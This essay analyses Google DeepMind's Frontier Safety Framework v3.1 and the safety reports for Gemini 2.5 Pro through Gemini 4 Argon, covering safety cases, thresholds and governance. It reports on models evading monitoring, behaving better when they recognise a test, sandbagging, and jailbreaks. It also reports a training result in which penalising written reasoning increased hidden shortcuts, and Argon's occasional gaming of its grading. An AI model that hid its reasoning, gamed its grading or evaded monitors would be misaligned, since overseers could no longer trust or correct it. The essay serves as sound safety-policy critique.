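A previously exploratory section of the framework now places a firm obligation on Google. When a model reaches the TCL, the company must periodically assess residual risk, including the risk from high-risk internal uses. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Reviewers must accept the residual risk before any external or high-risk internal deployment.

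In exchange, the same capability no longer requires a safety case. Google DeepMind used to treat it as a sign of possible severe harm and now treats it as a sign of significant but not severe harm. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of the TCL, under which the company still cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Severe misalignment risk now falls under the machine-learning R&D CCLs, so a model that had learned to evade monitoring would not need a safety case for misalignment unless it had also accelerated or automated AI research enough to reach one of those CCLs.

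Google may now also rely on evidence that a model seems well-behaved, which version 2.0 did not allow. At the TCL, Google may accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Companies should consider this evidence, but a model with good situational awareness may recognise a test and behave better during it. The evidence therefore becomes less reliable at the same threshold where Google may start to rely on it.

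### Three models under version 3.1

Suppose Google has three new models and wants to offer each of them to the public. Each has crossed only the threshold described.

Once a model passes the cyber alert threshold, Google must assess how close it is to the cyber CCL, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. The plan may add safeguards or, if the risk is acceptable and the CCL is still distant, raise the alert threshold. The framework has no cyber TCL, so it requires neither a residual risk assessment nor a safety case for the model, and Google treats the model's risk as acceptable for release.

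When a model reaches the stealth TCL, Google must assess the residual risk of misalignment before releasing the model publicly and before any high-risk internal use, such as letting it write security software. Google must repeat the assessment periodically and judge that the model's weights are secure enough. It does not have to write a safety case, and could decide that the risk is acceptable either because its safeguards work or because the model is very unlikely to have harmful propensities.

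At the cyber CCL, Google must develop safeguards against misuse and write a residual risk assessment and a safety case, and reviewers must accept the residual risk before release. The recommended security for the weights is Security Level 2+, a new standard that adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Material updates to the safety case after release go back to the reviewers. Employees could use the model internally before any of these steps, because Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by insiders.

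Google still decides for itself which capability levels a model has reached. A model that it places just below the cyber CCL is now exempt from the residual risk assessment as well as the safety case. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the framework also sets a TCL below the CCL, so a model that falls short of the CCL may still need a residual risk assessment.

### Outside assessment and the 2026 reorganisation

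*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal view from a team member at the research organisation GovAI, describes the update as a "meaningful improvement". The author welcomes TCLs because they prompt action before risks become severe, and finds the five-step risk management process easier to follow. The author also praises Google DeepMind for committing to stronger security, but "committing" slightly overstates the company's position, since it only recommends Security Level 2+ and may judge a different level adequate.

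The author is less impressed by the new governance section, a single paragraph stating that Google has allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures. Google DeepMind does not specify who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. It also does not explain when it would involve outside experts or what information they would receive. The author contrasts this with Anthropic, which has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

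The GovAI author also finds the thresholds vague. It is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth TCL, which the author considers arguably the most important one to get right. The CBRN TCL and CCL differ mainly in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and Google DeepMind does not explain the difference. This is a serious gap because that distinction determines whether Google has to write a safety case.

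Four months after version 3.1, Google reorganised some of the staff who assess these risks. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported on 28 August that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move in early September from DeepMind to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email and message-board discussions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots.

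Some members feared they would lose independence and access to the work of Gemini's developers, and would find it harder to ask the right research questions. A few asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Blueprint for Free Speech writes that the company refused. Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes. It said bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

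Google made the opposite argument in 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Those may not be the same people, but the team members in this move feared losing a similar closeness to model development.

Evaluators outside DeepMind may face less pressure to approve its models. But a lobbying division has its own interest in how safe Google's models appear, so it is poorly placed to provide that independence. Google needs evidence like the team's tests for nuclear, biological and chemical risks to decide whether a model has reached a CBRN threshold and therefore needs a safety case. Version 3.1 does not name the people who review safety cases, so readers cannot tell from the framework whether the move also affects who they are.

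## What Google has published with Gemini models, from 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4

Google publishes safety reports and model cards with its models. According to Google DeepMind's safety page, the reports contain the full results of its evaluations and its mitigation plans, and the cards summarise them. Google DeepMind does not promise on that page to publish safety cases. The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in April 2025, was six pages long, while the report on Gemini 4 Argon, published in October 2026, is more than 90 pages long. Google did not call either document a safety case.

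### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that this seemed to break AI safety promises Google had made to the US government and international bodies. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the magazine that nobody would put a car or a plane on the market and look into its safety later. Google said the card was forthcoming, but did not answer when Fortune asked whether it had submitted the model to government evaluators in the United States or Britain.

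Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance specialist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager". Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to say the company had broken its commitments, and that it would publish a more complete safety report once per model family. Bankston worried that Google might therefore stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as a model adapted for hacking or coding, which can behave very differently from the original.

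None of this broke the rules on safety cases. Version 2.0 of the framework required a safety case only for a model that had reached a misuse CCL, and only before general availability, which doesn't include an experimental release. The dispute was about Google's other promises of openness, and the critics had a good point there, because people could use the model for three weeks without any published account of its risks.

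The documents improved over the following months. In April, Google had promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". The introduction to its revised card of 9 May does not include this promise, but Phuong and colleagues' paper on stealth and situational awareness came out that month. By July, the card had grown to 17 pages, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Eight pages covered severe risks and half a page covered external evaluations.

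Google concluded that the model had not reached any CCL, but the model had crossed the alert threshold for the cyber CCL on help with high-impact attacks. In its technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, Google said that a revised model might reach the CCL within a few months, so the company had sped up its work on safeguards and was putting a response plan in place. The alert did not require a safety case, and Google could continue to release the model.

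### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google published the documents for its next major release much sooner. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 3 Pro card 18 November 2025, the day Google launched the model. Google also published a separate report that month on how it had applied the framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that it gives more information than earlier cards, but the additions it mentions are about training data, distribution and intended uses, and are meant to help developers. The introduction no longer includes a promise of a technical report for each model family.

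In the framework report, Google DeepMind explains how it models the risk of cyberattacks. Its staff studied several high-impact attacks and worked with specialists to estimate the cost of each step. They then considered how far foreseeable advances in AI could reduce those costs.

Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $600,000 goes on finding an unknown flaw in well-protected software. A model that cannot help with that step cannot bring the cost below $600,000, even if it does everything else for free, and this is far short of the tenfold cut that version 2.0 used as its threshold. A developer could therefore test the model on that step and argue that failure there limits the harm. This safety argument would still depend on the cost estimate being right and on the testers having brought out the model's full ability.

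Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. It crossed the cyber alert threshold but did not reach the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a document-tracking service. Google said its mitigations remained active. Eight months after the Gemini 2.5 technical report, Google's most advanced model was therefore still between the alert threshold and the CCL, the level that requires a safety case. This could be because the models improved slowly or because the two thresholds are far apart, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing where Google set both.

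None of the three models was found to have reached a CCL, so the framework did not require Google to write a safety case for any of them. This finding is close to the conclusion of an inability argument, but a full argument also has to explain why the harm requires the tested capability and why the tests would have detected it. Phuong and colleagues tried to make such an argument for scheming. Google has no obligation to make one for the other risks, although a mistaken inability finding would exempt a dangerous model from every later check.

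### The two releases of Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two stages. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it on 30 September as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the first users were trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. They received the model without its cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced that the model was available to everyone.

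The two stages need different safety arguments. For the public release, Google has to show that its safeguards stop people from misusing the model. It had switched off some of those safeguards for the Fairwind release, so it had to rely on who the users were, how well it had checked them and how well they protected their access. Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals around the world use. The same ability that helps defenders find such flaws and get them repaired could help attackers break into hospitals.

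Version 3.1 of the framework counts both stages as external deployments. So if Argon had reached the cyber CCL, Google needed a safety case, and reviewers had to accept the remaining risk, before the defenders received Argon. The exception for low-risk releases might have let Google skip the capability assessment for this group, but not the review.

### The Argon report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out with the general release on 13 October, and the model card has the same date. So the defenders had been using the model for up to two weeks before the public could read the report. This delay is easier to justify than the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had chosen the users and kept the group small.

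This report covers much more than the early cards did, with separate chapters on three kinds of misuse and on loss of control, which is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intent and people cannot stop it.

| Area | Capability levels assessed | Separate section on external testing | Where the safeguards appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | CCL and TCL | Yes | Tests of coverage and of resistance to attack |
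| Cybersecurity | CCL | Yes | Tests of coverage and of resistance to attack |
| Harmful manipulation | CCL | Yes | No section in the chapter on misuse safeguards |
| Loss of control | CCL and TCL | Not in the capability assessment | A section on monitoring and prevention |

Misuse safeguards undergo two kinds of tests. Coverage evaluations measure whether the safeguards apply to the right range of dangerous requests. Adversarial robustness tests measure whether an attacker can get past them with a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that makes a model ignore its restrictions, and how severe the results would be. A safety case needs both, because even a filter that nobody can bypass is of little use if it doesn't cover half of the dangerous requests.

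Google tested these safeguards for cybersecurity and CBRN, the two areas where a safety case would depend on them most if Argon had reached the CCLs. This does not prove that Argon had reached either one, since Google DeepMind (2025) said when it announced version 3.0 that it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a CCL. The misuse headings in the Argon report list assessments of the CCLs but not the results, and none mentions a safety case.

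Tests may also fail to show whether a model has reached a CCL. The cautious choice is for the developer to assume that it has and write a safety case. If developers could treat an inconclusive result as a pass, they would have less reason to run tests that might settle the question.

It is also unclear who would review the case. In an update on its responsible AI work, Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. This is more specific than the "appropriate governance function" in version 3.1. But approving a launch is a broader task than reviewing a safety case, and the forum may rely on others to do the review.

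One section of the CBRN chapter covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). Barrett and colleagues had criticised Phuong and colleagues for taking no measures against sandbagging. The cybersecurity and manipulation chapters have sections on elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability) but no separate section on sandbagging.

### Loss of control and hidden reasoning

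The headings on machine-learning R&D give Google's conclusions. The first is that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the second is that AI is automating some parts of the work but "humans remain involved". A model reaches the lower machine-learning R&D CCL only if its use has substantially sped up AI progress, so the first finding implies that Argon had not reached it. The higher CCL requires full automation, which the second finding appears to rule out.

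These findings describe what had happened by the time Google wrote the report. Engineers may need months to reorganise their work around a new model, so a lack of acceleration at release is weak evidence about how much the same model will speed up work later. The second finding is useful as an early sign of later effects. For example, if people are still involved only to check the model's work, full automation could come sooner than if the model still depended on them for ideas.

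The report then has a "holistic assessment" of loss-of-control risks, about 11 pages long, which covers the main findings, scope, details and key assumptions. The assumptions alone take up about three pages. This part of the report is the closest in structure to a safety case. A critic can use the scope to see which uses of the model the conclusion covers, and the assumptions to see what would undermine it. Barrett and colleagues had found the scope of the Gemini 2.5 Pro argument unclear.

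A result Google published the same day shows why such assumptions need testing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run only by reading the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed the increase in hidden shortcuts.

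This matters for safety cases because version 3.1 names monitoring of written reasoning as a possible safeguard against misalignment. An argument based on such monitoring depends on the assumption that the reasoning still reveals what the model is doing, and the experiment shows that training can unintentionally weaken that assumption. Google gave the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A safety case could make this practice a condition, so that the argument no longer holds if developers train on the reasoning.

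Dragan and Popa also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The absence of sabotage is reassuring about the situations Google tested, unless Argon recognised them as tests. The gaming is a milder problem than scheming, but it is a reason to look for more serious forms of the problem.

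### How close the Argon report comes to a safety case

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay that examines Google's documents on Gemini 3 Pro among others, offers a practical test for such publications. An outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations and finally to the risk that remains. If any of these steps is missing, the document may still be honest and detailed, but the reader has to trust the company's judgement.

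Argon's report has a place for each link: threat models, capability tests, safeguards and, for loss of control, an overall assessment. This structure makes it a better basis for a safety case than a model card with a table of scores. The misuse part is structurally less complete because it ends with a conclusion about safeguards and has no overall assessment of the remaining risk. Shah and colleagues said in 2025 that this step needed more research.

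The Fairwind release would also need its own argument. Google describes the programme in a section of about two pages on trusted access, in the mitigations chapter. The jailbreak tests provide little evidence about users in the programme, because Google has already removed the cyber guardrails they would otherwise have to defeat. A safety case for these users would have to cover stolen accounts, dishonest insiders, and how quickly Google could notice misuse and cut off access.

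### Carbon, Neon and other companies

Google continued to release models quickly after Argon. By 28 October, selected users had access to Gemini 4 Carbon, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored nine points above Argon on its capability index. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November. As of 23 November, Google DeepMind's list of model cards included neither Carbon nor Neon, although the company had updated the list on 5 November for a smaller model.

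Google may have done an assessment without publishing a card. Carbon's release was limited, and Neon had been out for only five days. Version 3.1 also lets Google rely on an earlier assessment if it believes that a new model's improvements do not undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. But Carbon's higher score makes that belief worth explaining. Without a card for Carbon, outsiders could not tell whether Google had applied its conclusions about Argon to Carbon or done a new assessment.

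Anthropic (2025) published its argument about sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 in a partly redacted pilot report, together with an external review by the evaluator METR. Anthropic's policy did not yet require the report for that model. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. That rule covers internal use more broadly than Google's does, but outsiders can check the arguments only if OpenAI publishes the cases.
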